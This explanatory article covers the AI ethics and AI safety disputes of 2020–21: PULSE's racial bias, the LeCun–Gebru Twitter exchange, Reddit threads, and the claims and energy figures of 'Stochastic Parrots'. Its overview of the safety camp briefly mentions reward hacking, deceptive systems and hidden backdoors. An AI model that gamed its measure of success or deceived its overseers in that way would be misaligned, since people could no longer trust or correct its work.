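# r/MachineLearning and the AI ethics disputes of 2020–21: PULSE, Timnit Gebru's exit from Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

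## What is r/MachineLearning, and who are the ethics and safety camps?

r/MachineLearning is a Reddit forum for machine learning research, where mostly pseudonymous users post, comment and vote. In 2020 its users argued over two disputes that divided AI researchers. In June an image tool called PULSE turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into the face of a white man, and the quarrel about why it did so ended with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, leaving Twitter. In December Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a conflict over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models. Both disputes mixed technical questions with questions about the conduct of well-known people in the field. On Twitter and inside Google, researchers argued about these things under their own names, in view of employers and colleagues.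 On the forum they could argue without names, before a large audience with an interest in the same research.

Training data are the examples from which a machine learning system learns its task, such as labelled photos or pages of text. A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The best-known one in 2020 was OpenAI's GPT-3.

### The forum

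The forum has roughly 3.1 million members today, according to *About r/MachineLearning* in The Hive Index, a directory of online communities. Based on the yearly growth figures listed there, membership came close to doubling in 2020, from about 850,000 to 1.5 million. Joining takes one click, and few members are online at any moment. A copy of *Knowledge discovery with GPT3*, a thread by the pseudonymous user kaxapi, saved on 4 December 2020, the week Gebru left Google, shows 1,457 users online.

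On the same page, the tag [D] before the title marks the thread as a discussion. Each comment has a score based on readers' upvotes and downvotes, and Reddit normally places high-scoring comments near the top, so voters decide what a casual visitor reads first. A sidebar lists past question-and-answer sessions with prominent researchers. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio each held one in 2014, and Google Brain, the laboratory that housed Gebru's team, held sessions in 2016 and 2017. LeCun and Google were therefore familiar names on the forum well before its users began arguing about them.

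Moderators remove memes, off-topic posts and personal attacks, the last under a rule that reads "Be nice", according to *r/MachineLearning*, a guide to the forum from the trade blog AI Expert Network. The forum's current description sends beginners' questions and career advice to other forums, and posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks, to r/singularity. As written, the AGI rule excludes much of the AI safety camp's subject, while a biased image tool remains on topic. The rule may be newer than the disputes, because the sidebar of December 2020 redirects beginners and job-seekers but doesn't mention AGI.

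No published study appears to have measured what r/MachineLearning's users think about AI ethics or AI safety. The closest is *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025). Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues analysed 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums, including r/MachineLearning, and found slightly more trust than distrust in generative AI. But the posts begin in November 2022, after the disputes, and trust in generative AI doesn't show which camp a user sympathises with. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) offers weak evidence at most. It found that users of technology forums such as r/technology mainly discussed technical advances, while users of r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets took more interest in social effects. Any statement about what "the forum" believed in 2020 therefore rests on particular threads and the votes of the users who took part.

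### Two camps and a third group

The AI ethics camp consists of researchers who focus on present harms of AI, such as bias, poor labour conditions and concentrated corporate power. They argue from harms that someone has already measured. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traces the field to a workshop first held in 2014, whose founders worried about software that decides who gets a loan or who awaits trial in jail. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photo. The services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women, apparently because the web photos used to train them overrepresented men and white and Western people. At the startup Clarifai, Deborah Raji's team discovered that their filter for nudity and violence more often flagged people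 of colour, who also appeared more often in the pornography and other material used to train it.

The ethics camp thinks better data would fix only part of this. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a tradition that traces such failures to institutions as well as code. In this view, software repeats old inequalities and spreads them at scale. Researchers in this tradition ask whose values a system serves, and they seek remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say in design. They object when others prioritize existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, because attention and money are limited and the people whom AI harms today would have to wait.

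Researchers in the AI safety camp focus on loss of control, deceptive systems and catastrophic risk from more capable AI. They argue that companies keep building more capable systems, that nobody has a dependable way to make such a system pursue what its makers intend, and that a mistake with a system more capable than its overseers might be impossible to correct. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in general terms. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned it into engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what the designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise work they cannot easily check.

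Safety researchers concede that the probabilities are uncertain but deny that this justifies waiting. They argue that a large enough loss deserves attention even when it is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, takes its title from this idea. Some people within the field share the worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023).

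Most machine learning researchers work in neither camp. When Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, only 6,442, about 6%, had ethics or safety as their main topic. An author who writes about faster training may still hold strong views on either subject. But a forum for machine learning research draws heavily on this third group, and many of the group's members resist both camps. They can tell the ethics camp that an engineer cannot know from a call for "justice" what to change in a model, and the safety camp that nobody can test a machine that does not exist. The group's best-known representative is LeCun, who publicly dismisses existential risk.

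The ethics camp met resistance from the start. Moritz Hardt, who co-founded the 2014 workshop, told Simonite that the usual belief then was that humans were biased and algorithms were not: "People thought it was silly to work on this." But the third group does care about ethical questions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the top conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. They placed moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, and low trust in Facebook.

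### The divide in Gebru's words

Gebru had stated the ethics camp's priorities four years before leaving Google. At the field's main conference in 2016, she counted six Black people, all of whom she already knew, among 8,500 attendees. In a Facebook post afterwards, quoted by Simonite, she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. She added that if the people making the technology excluded many others, it would benefit a few and harm a great many.

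The two camps clashed publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints the letter's central questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the letter within days.

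They endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these, according to their statement as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that harms come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. Mitchell was sharper in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

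The two camps had more in common than the tone suggests. The letter also insisted that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", which is close to the ethics camp's complaint about corporate power. "Stochastic Parrots" and the letter both favored outside control over the companies, but for different purposes.

### How researchers have measured the divide

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. From papers published between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither. They scored each remaining paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches, so 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics and anything between means mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers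 and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same camp. If two groups of similar size paired off at random, roughly 50% of links would do so.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation. Authors are labelled by their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people more likely to get the same label. Taken strictly, the definitions even rule out a joint paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, since its keywords would count in both records. Links between the camps must therefore involve people with mixed records whom the analysis placed on one side, and 51% of the repeat authors have mixed records. Roytburg and Miller found that their figure was well above those from networks with randomly shuffled labels.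 But shuffling also breaks the connection between a shared paper and a shared label, so the check does not remove the problem.

Their results for distance are less dramatic. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. Co-authorship also shows only who works together, not who reads or dislikes whom.

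Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the camps study. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from laboratories' own websites. Some subjects belong almost wholly to one side:

| | Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Racial disparity, facial recognition, no way to appeal an automated decision | Catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors, self-improving systems | Opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use |
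| Remedies | Participation by affected people, fairness across overlapping groups | Reverse-engineering a model's internal workings, monitoring its written reasoning | Learning human values and preferences, auditing, privacy protection |

The two camps often study the same subjects with different aims. Ethics researchers want explanations that a person who was denied a loan can act on, while safety researchers want to see inside a model so they can monitor and control it.

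Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model rate how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, 72 as coexisting with the other field, 59 as building bridges and 32 as confronting it. Confrontation was rare on both sides but more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). The ratings are rough, since the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read its reasons and revised some of their scores. "Disengaged" is also a loaded word. They define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also apply it to papers that have no reason to mention the other field, such as a paper on fair lending that doesn't discuss runaway AI. Still, so few papers were confrontational that their readers would find little of the open hostility of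 2023. The dataset leaves out social media, where much of the arguing happens.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short texts about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits; a control group saw none. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. In the first experiment, these headlines also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of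 present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that people have a limited amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they read about last. But the ethics camp's complaint is mostly about money, talent and law, which the experiments did not measure. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes that complaint about Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order on AI, since revoked. The order mentioned civil rights, discrimination and labour, but it placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models and of future systems above a set threshold of computing power.

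## Did PULSE's bias come from its data or its algorithm?

PULSE takes a small, blurred picture of a face and produces a large, sharp one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), the Duke University paper that introduced the method, reports enlarging pictures from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, so each pixel of the input has to become 4,096 pixels of the output. Many different sharp faces could have produced the same blurred picture, so any enlarging method needs some way to choose one.

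### How PULSE settles on a face

Earlier methods usually trained a neural network on pairs of blurred and sharp photos to minimize squared error, the squared difference at each pixel between the network's output and the true sharp photo. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the sharp faces that fit the input, weighted by how common they are. Averaging many faces smooths out fine detail, so these methods tended to give blurry results.

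PULSE avoids the averaging by searching among the faces that StyleGAN can generate. StyleGAN is a model that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and researchers at Nvidia had already trained it on a photo collection called Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). PULSE starts from random numbers, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the input and measures how much the two small images differ. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds. The search stays close to the kind of numbers StyleGAN received in training, because very different numbers tend to give unrealistic faces.

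A different random start can lead to a different face that fits the input just as well. The output is therefore an invented person whose photo would look like the input when shrunk. The faces are convincing. In a test with smaller images, 40 raters gave them an average of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photos.

### The argument on Twitter

On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user called Bomze posted a version of PULSE that anyone could try. The next day another user ran a pixelated photo of Barack Obama through it and posted the result, which showed a white man. PULSE also gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and made Muhammad Ali white, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, an opinion piece critical of LeCun.

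The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), by the Stanford PhD student Andrey Kurenkov, reproduces many of the tweets that followed. On 21 June LeCun replied to a professor who had said the Obama image showed the dangers of AI bias. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote. He argued that PULSE made everyone look white because FFHQ consists mainly of photos of white people, and that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African.

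Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* quotes her as saying, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She wrote that people were not listening to researchers like her even during worldwide protests against racism, and pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had just given at a computer vision conference. She had argued there that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

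LeCun answered on 22 June with a 17-tweet thread. He denied having said that data was the only cause of bias and said he had been talking about PULSE in particular. He listed five sources of bias: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. But he maintained that data was the main source in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw input. He closed by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion in which nobody assumed bad intent, and Gebru replied that she had better things to do.

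By then the technical disagreement was fairly narrow. LeCun and Gebru both accepted that bias has several causes, but they disagreed about how much of it better data would fix. The quarrel moved to LeCun's manner. Critics accused him of tone policing, or objecting to how people express a complaint instead of answering it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor pointed out that his thread asked Gebru no questions and ended by telling a Black woman scholar to control her emotions. Others objected that he was explaining Gebru's own subject to her. LeCun replied that he had written the thread for everyone following the exchange, most of whom knew less about the subject than she did.

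LeCun's defenders answered that he was arguing in good faith and that a mob had misread him. One anonymous user worried that the norms of the social justice movement were making it harder to debate ideas. LeCun endorsed that view on Facebook on 25 June. Kurenkov, who sided with the critics, thought LeCun's first tweet was ambiguous and Gebru's reading of it was reasonable, so he thought LeCun could simply have thanked her for the correction.

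Later on 25 June LeCun wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry "that the way I communicated here became the story". Gebru did not consider this an apology for what he had done. She wrote that it had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, also apologized. On Sunday 28 June LeCun asked people to stop attacking one another, and Gebru in particular, and said farewell to Twitter. He was back by 12 March 2021, when he disputed an article about Facebook and misinformation (The Next Web, 2021).

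### Same data, different method

People in the exchange used "bias" in different senses. LeCun meant dataset bias, skew in a system's output that comes from what its training data contains or leaves out. Several critics brought up inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method that make it prefer some answers over others, whatever the data. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, raised bias amplification, in which the output is more skewed than the data. LeCun's own first tweet described amplification, since he said that the training photos were *mainly* of white people but that the system made *everyone* look white.

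Suppose a blurred face fits two sharp faces equally well, and 70% of the training faces resemble the first. A method that samples in proportion to the training data returns the first face 70% of the time, so its output is as skewed as the data. Another method, trained on the same data, always picks the most likely face. It returns the first face every time, so its output is more skewed than the data.

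The way a system measures its errors can matter too. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, tweeted that a system trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimized squared error, whereas more people might look Black if it minimized absolute error, the plain size of the difference. Take a single pixel whose brightness is 0.8 in 70% of the matching faces and 0.3 in the other 30%. Squared error is lowest at the mean:

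0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

Absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.8, which doesn't reflect the minority at all. Squared error gives a compromise that matches neither group. El Mhamdi was right that the choice of error measure changes the result on the same data, but in this example the effect is the opposite of the one he described.

PULSE shrinks its output and compares it with the blurred input. It never compares its output with a true sharp face, and it doesn't sample in proportion or look for the likeliest face. How often it returns each kind of face depends on where its searches end, which has to be found by experiment.

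### What the experiments found

During the dispute, Menon and colleagues at Duke added a section on bias to their paper, testing several explanations. One was that PULSE searched too narrow a region of StyleGAN's faces. Another was that suitable faces existed but the search missed them. Changing the region and trying many random starts made no apparent difference, though the paper gives no figures for either test.

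They also checked whether searches failed more often for people of color, since the first public version of the code returned a face even when it found no good match. They ran PULSE on 100 faces from each group in FairFace, a racially balanced collection. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and between 87.0% and 90.2% for the other groups. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches cannot be the main reason faces turned white.

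The remaining possible source of the bias was StyleGAN itself. The team cited Salminen and colleagues, who had found that 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. This partly supports LeCun, because the skew existed before PULSE began its search. But a generator's output depends on its training method as well as its training photos. StyleGAN belongs to a family of models that can underrepresent rarer parts of their data, and the Duke team acknowledged that this might have made the bias worse. The count covers only StyleGAN's output, so it can't show whether StyleGAN was more skewed than FFHQ.

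In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues ran a cleaner test with cats and dogs. They trained one generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, another on the reverse and a third on equal numbers. Then they used PULSE to enlarge 8-by-8-pixel photos of the animals. With the first generator, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. With the second, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats but only one of 500 cats into a dog. With the balanced generator, the error rates were similar: PULSE turned 160 of 500 cats into dogs and 179 of 500 dogs into cats.

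Neither the Duke team nor the later researchers discussed here retrained the system on Senegalese faces. The experiment with cats and dogs is the closest substitute, and it suggests LeCun's prediction was right, because reversing the proportions of cats and dogs in the training data also reversed the bias.

The same experiment shows that data wasn't the whole cause. When 20% of the generator's training images were cats, 20% of the test photos were too, but only about 5% of PULSE's outputs were. Jalal and colleagues then used the same generator with another method, Posterior Sampling, which draws an image at random according to how probable each one is given the blurred input. About 18% of its outputs were cats. The data and the generator were identical, so the difference must come from the method.

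Posterior Sampling still got 56% of the cats wrong and only 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues proved that a trade-off like this is unavoidable. If one group is a majority and the blur can hide which group a picture belongs to, no method can both preserve each group's share of the output and make errors at the same rate for every group, so someone has to decide which matters more.

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues trained five image-enlarging methods, once on the human-face dataset FairFace and once on a subset of it in which more than 80% of the faces were white. The table shows how often a race classifier assigned the enlarged face to a different group from the original.

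| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adjusted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| DDRM, a diffusion method | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |

Training on balanced data improved all five methods' fairness scores, but by different amounts. DDRM went from the least fair to one of the fairest, while Posterior Sampling changed little. All five still failed statistical tests of equal treatment, and PULSE now had the worst fairness scores.

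The researchers also averaged many faces and shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels, so that the input carried almost no information about race. After training on mostly white faces, PULSE turned nearly all of these inputs into white faces. Training on balanced data led to a different skew, with no white faces and almost all outputs classified as Southeast Asian or Latino.

These figures have weaknesses. The balanced collection was also about four times larger, so balance may not explain all of the improvement. The classifier is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace, although Laszkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by testing only on photos it had labeled correctly.

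Work on other image systems points the same way. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studied nine neural networks that compress photos of faces and found racial bias in all of them. At high compression, African faces tended to come out with lighter skin. Balanced training data reduced the bias only in some cases. The type of network also mattered, because diffusion models lightened skin severely and a model built like StyleGAN, with a generator and a critic trained against each other, did not. Some of the measured bias came from the classifier, whose error rates on blurred images varied with skin color, so the 2024 results may have the same problem.

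Even the settings of a finished model can change the skew. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) examined guidance, a setting that controls how strongly an image generator follows the user's text. Changing it altered the racial mix of the people in the images without retraining. The majority group gained at a minority's expense for "author", but the reverse happened for "scientist".

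Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, makes the general case against what she calls "the myth of the impartial model". According to a summary by the research organization FinRegLab, developers' choices about how long to train a model, or whether to use techniques that protect the privacy of people in the data, can affect its accuracy for underrepresented groups. *Bias in the Machine?* explains her argument that correcting the data instead would require developers to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and label them completely. LeCun's recommendation to show a system equal numbers of each category during training also requires someone to choose the categories first, for example by deciding whether South and East Asians form one group or two. One researcher replied to him that equalizing the categories is itself an algorithmic choice.

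LeCun was therefore right about the direction of PULSE's bias and the reason for it, but his critics were right that the method affected its strength. This doesn't settle Gebru's broader objection about who benefits from such systems and who gets hurt. Even a perfectly balanced version of PULSE would generate faces of people who don't exist, and someone could mistake one for the face of a suspect in a blurred photo.

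The Duke team addressed that danger in a model card, a short document stating what a model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. Gebru and Mitchell had helped introduce the format in 2019. In the card, the team describes the face version of PULSE as purely an art project and warns against using it to identify anyone. They also note that CelebA HQ, the standard set of test photos in this field, is almost 90% white, so researchers who rely on it may not notice racial bias. In the team's original tests on those photos, PULSE had found a match every time.

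### The argument on Reddit

PULSE prompted a thread on r/MachineLearning about the technical question of "data bias vs inductive bias". Kurenkov reported that people still disagreed about what to conclude from the wider debate.

Reddit users also argued about what responsibilities researchers have when they work with skewed data. LeCun had started this dispute by tweeting that engineers should worry about bias more than researchers should, because it does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. David Ha of Google objected that as long as researchers measure progress on biased data, their methods will become biased too, and engineers won't fix this by retraining on better data. The Duke team's experience with CelebA HQ supports Ha's argument.

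One commenter quoted in The Gradient saw plenty of anger but no practical advice. Good data is expensive, the commenter wrote, and research would suffer if everyone had to collect their own. The commenter suggested that it might be enough to label a model as trained on a convenience sample, meaning whatever data was easiest to get, and leave the risk to users. Another commenter replied that researchers could, at no cost, give underrepresented groups more weight in training, test how different weights affect both accuracy and bias, and report what they find. A third pointed out that other sciences routinely disclose when their participants are unrepresentative. Even the first commenter accepted a warning label, so they mainly disagreed about whether researchers must also measure the bias and try to reduce it.

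The post that drew the most attention listed eight "toxicity problems" in machine learning culture, including broken peer review, results that others could not reproduce, and pressure to publish at any cost. It received about 3,300 upvotes and nearly 600 comments in a week, according to Synced's *Viral Post Highlights 'Toxicity Problems' in the Machine Learning Community*. The poster wrote that LeCun's comments might have been "insensitive" but the backlash was excessive, and that treating every negative comment in a scientific discussion as a matter of race and gender "creates a toxic environment".

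The post was popular, but its vote count doesn't show how many voters agreed with the part about LeCun, since someone fed up with peer review also had reason to upvote it.

The same week Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, who would himself come into conflict with Gebru that December, tweeted that the field "has a problem with inclusiveness". He warned that without diversity it could overlook or play down problems that affect particular communities. He urged people to call out bad behavior, as LeCun's critics believed they had done, but also asked them not to "demean, discourage, or attack" one another. The Reddit poster had complained about similar behavior.

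## What did "Stochastic Parrots" argue, and what has held up?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. BERT, a Google model that researchers widely adopted in 2019, had 340 million. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion by early 2021. The paper reviewed earlier research and included no new experiments. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the published version "bland and uncontroversial" and wondered why Google had minded it.

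### The paper's argument

The paper begins with the energy used to train language models. It cites an estimate that training a translation model, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In the same research, raising a standard translation quality score by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. Such prices keep poorer research groups out. The environmental harm also falls on people who gain little from the models. Bender and her co-authors ask whether residents of the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, should bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

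"Stochastic Parrots" next argues that a larger web scrape is not a more diverse one, because each step of collection favors similar people. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI then filtered GPT-3's web data by keeping pages that resembled GPT-2's training data. The filter for another large collection dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which probably removed some writing by LGBTQ communities along with the pornography. Social attitudes also change, so a model that is expensive to retrain can preserve outdated ones.

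Nobody can correct such problems without knowing what the data contain. The paper uses "documentation debt" for datasets that nobody documented during collection and that are now too large to document. It recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

"Stochastic Parrots" also criticizes how researchers were spending their effort. About a quarter of the papers it sampled from the main language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were competing for high scores on tests of language understanding. Earlier studies had removed accidental clues from such tests and shown that the models had been relying on them. A high score could therefore come from patterns in the wording, and the effort spent on achieving it could not go to other approaches or languages.

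"Stochastic Parrots" argues that language pairs form, such as the words on a page, with meaning, which includes what a writer wants to convey. A language model trains on form alone. Readers habitually make sense of text by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions, even when there isn't one, so they supply much of the coherence they find. Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

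The harms "Stochastic Parrots" describes follow from readers taking such text at face value. Extremists could fill a message board with generated posts from fake sympathizers to draw in recruits. Fluent mistranslation was already dangerous. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

The recommendations in "Stochastic Parrots" are mostly about planning. Researchers should weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, report energy use, choose their data carefully, and consult people whom a system might hurt. Before building a model, they should imagine that it has failed and work backward to the causes. The paper also suggests watermarking synthetic text and doing more research into how models achieve their results. It advocates moving away from ever larger models, though it says they may help with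 some tasks, such as captioning for deaf people.

### Jeff Dean's objection and the energy figures

The day after Gebru announced her exit, Jeff Dean raised two technical objections to the paper in an email to his staff at Google, reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies" and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. Bender answered that the draft had 128 references and would probably gain more, according to a news article reposted on cur.at. The published version has at least 158. It discusses methods for shrinking models and tools for measuring energy use, but it still relies on the estimate of 284 tonnes.

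That estimate was far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), including Dean, used Google's own records and put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Emma Strubell's team, which made the estimate, had assumed that the search trained thousands of full-size models. It actually tested designs on a small stand-in task, which explains a factor of 18.7, and Google's efficient chips and data centers explain the remaining factor of about 5. The search also only had to be run once. According to Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, it emitted about 1,300 times as much as training the model it found, and several later papers confused the two. "Stochastic Parrots" mentions the search but calls the whole process a "training procedure", so a reader could easily make the same mistake.

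GPT-3 is a better test of the paper's concern, because it is one of the models the paper is about. Patterson and colleagues calculate energy as training time multiplied by the number of processors, the average power of each, and an allowance for cooling and other overhead in the data center. For GPT-3, with rounded inputs, that gives:

355 hours × 10,000 processors × 0.33 kW × 1.10 ≈ 1,290,000 kWh

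At the average American emission rate of 0.429 kg per kWh, this comes to about 552 tonnes, roughly three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The cited estimate was 88 times too high for the system it described and about half the figure for GPT-3.

| System | Parameters | Share active for each word or word fragment | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
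|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design search behind the 284-tonne estimate | 64 million per model | 100% | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | 86 | 47 |
| GShard-600B | 619 billion | 0.25% | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 0.10% | 179 | 59 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 1,287 | 552 |

Dean was right that efficiency could improve greatly. But *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* came out in April 2021, a month after "Stochastic Parrots", so Bender and her co-authors could not have used its corrections. Strubell later accepted that correcting the estimate was a normal part of science, but objected that Dean, a far more senior researcher, kept bringing up the error when it was barely relevant.

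In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Google researchers forecast that emissions from training would fall. They calculated that better models, newer chips and cleaner electricity had together made it possible to cut emissions 747-fold within four years for a model of the same quality. Developers used much of the gain to build bigger models and serve more people. Emissions from Google's data centers rose 13% in 2023, and the company's environmental report cited the "AI transition", though Dean told Fortune (2024) that AI was getting more blame than it deserved. The rise doesn't refute the forecast about training, since data centers also run finished models and do much other work.

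The energy used to run models has become a larger concern than the energy used to train them, as "Stochastic Parrots" suggested it might. In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, excluding training. At that rate, about 5.4 billion prompts would use as much electricity as training GPT-3. The paper's warning about energy has held up in the sense that total use is substantial even though each prompt uses very little, but its best-known number has not held up.

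### Goldberg and Lissack

Yoav Goldberg, who had raised bias amplification during the PULSE dispute, agreed with most of the paper and urged people to read it. But *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) argued that the paper was wrong to focus on model size. A small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce text without understanding. If people associate the dangers with size, they may conclude that small models are safe.

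Google's energy figures support Goldberg. GShard-600B has three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about one fifty-fifth of the energy to train, because only a small part of it is active at any moment. Gebru replied on social media that "Stochastic Parrots" counted the amount of data as part of a model's size. Goldberg found that reading odd and answered that the paper shows only that a lot of data doesn't guarantee quality, not that a lot of good data would do harm.

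But he went too far in writing that none of the paper's criticisms was about size. The paper cites a study in which larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that extract personal information from their training data. Its main argument also depends indirectly on size, because few readers would mistake a very small model's output for a thoughtful person's writing.

Goldberg's other complaint was that the paper presents a political opinion as though nobody could disagree. In his reading, Bender and her co-authors want models to reflect the world as it should be, whereas many users need a model of language as people actually use it. For example, a filter for abusive posts has to recognize slurs, and a historian may want a model that keeps the prejudices in the source texts.

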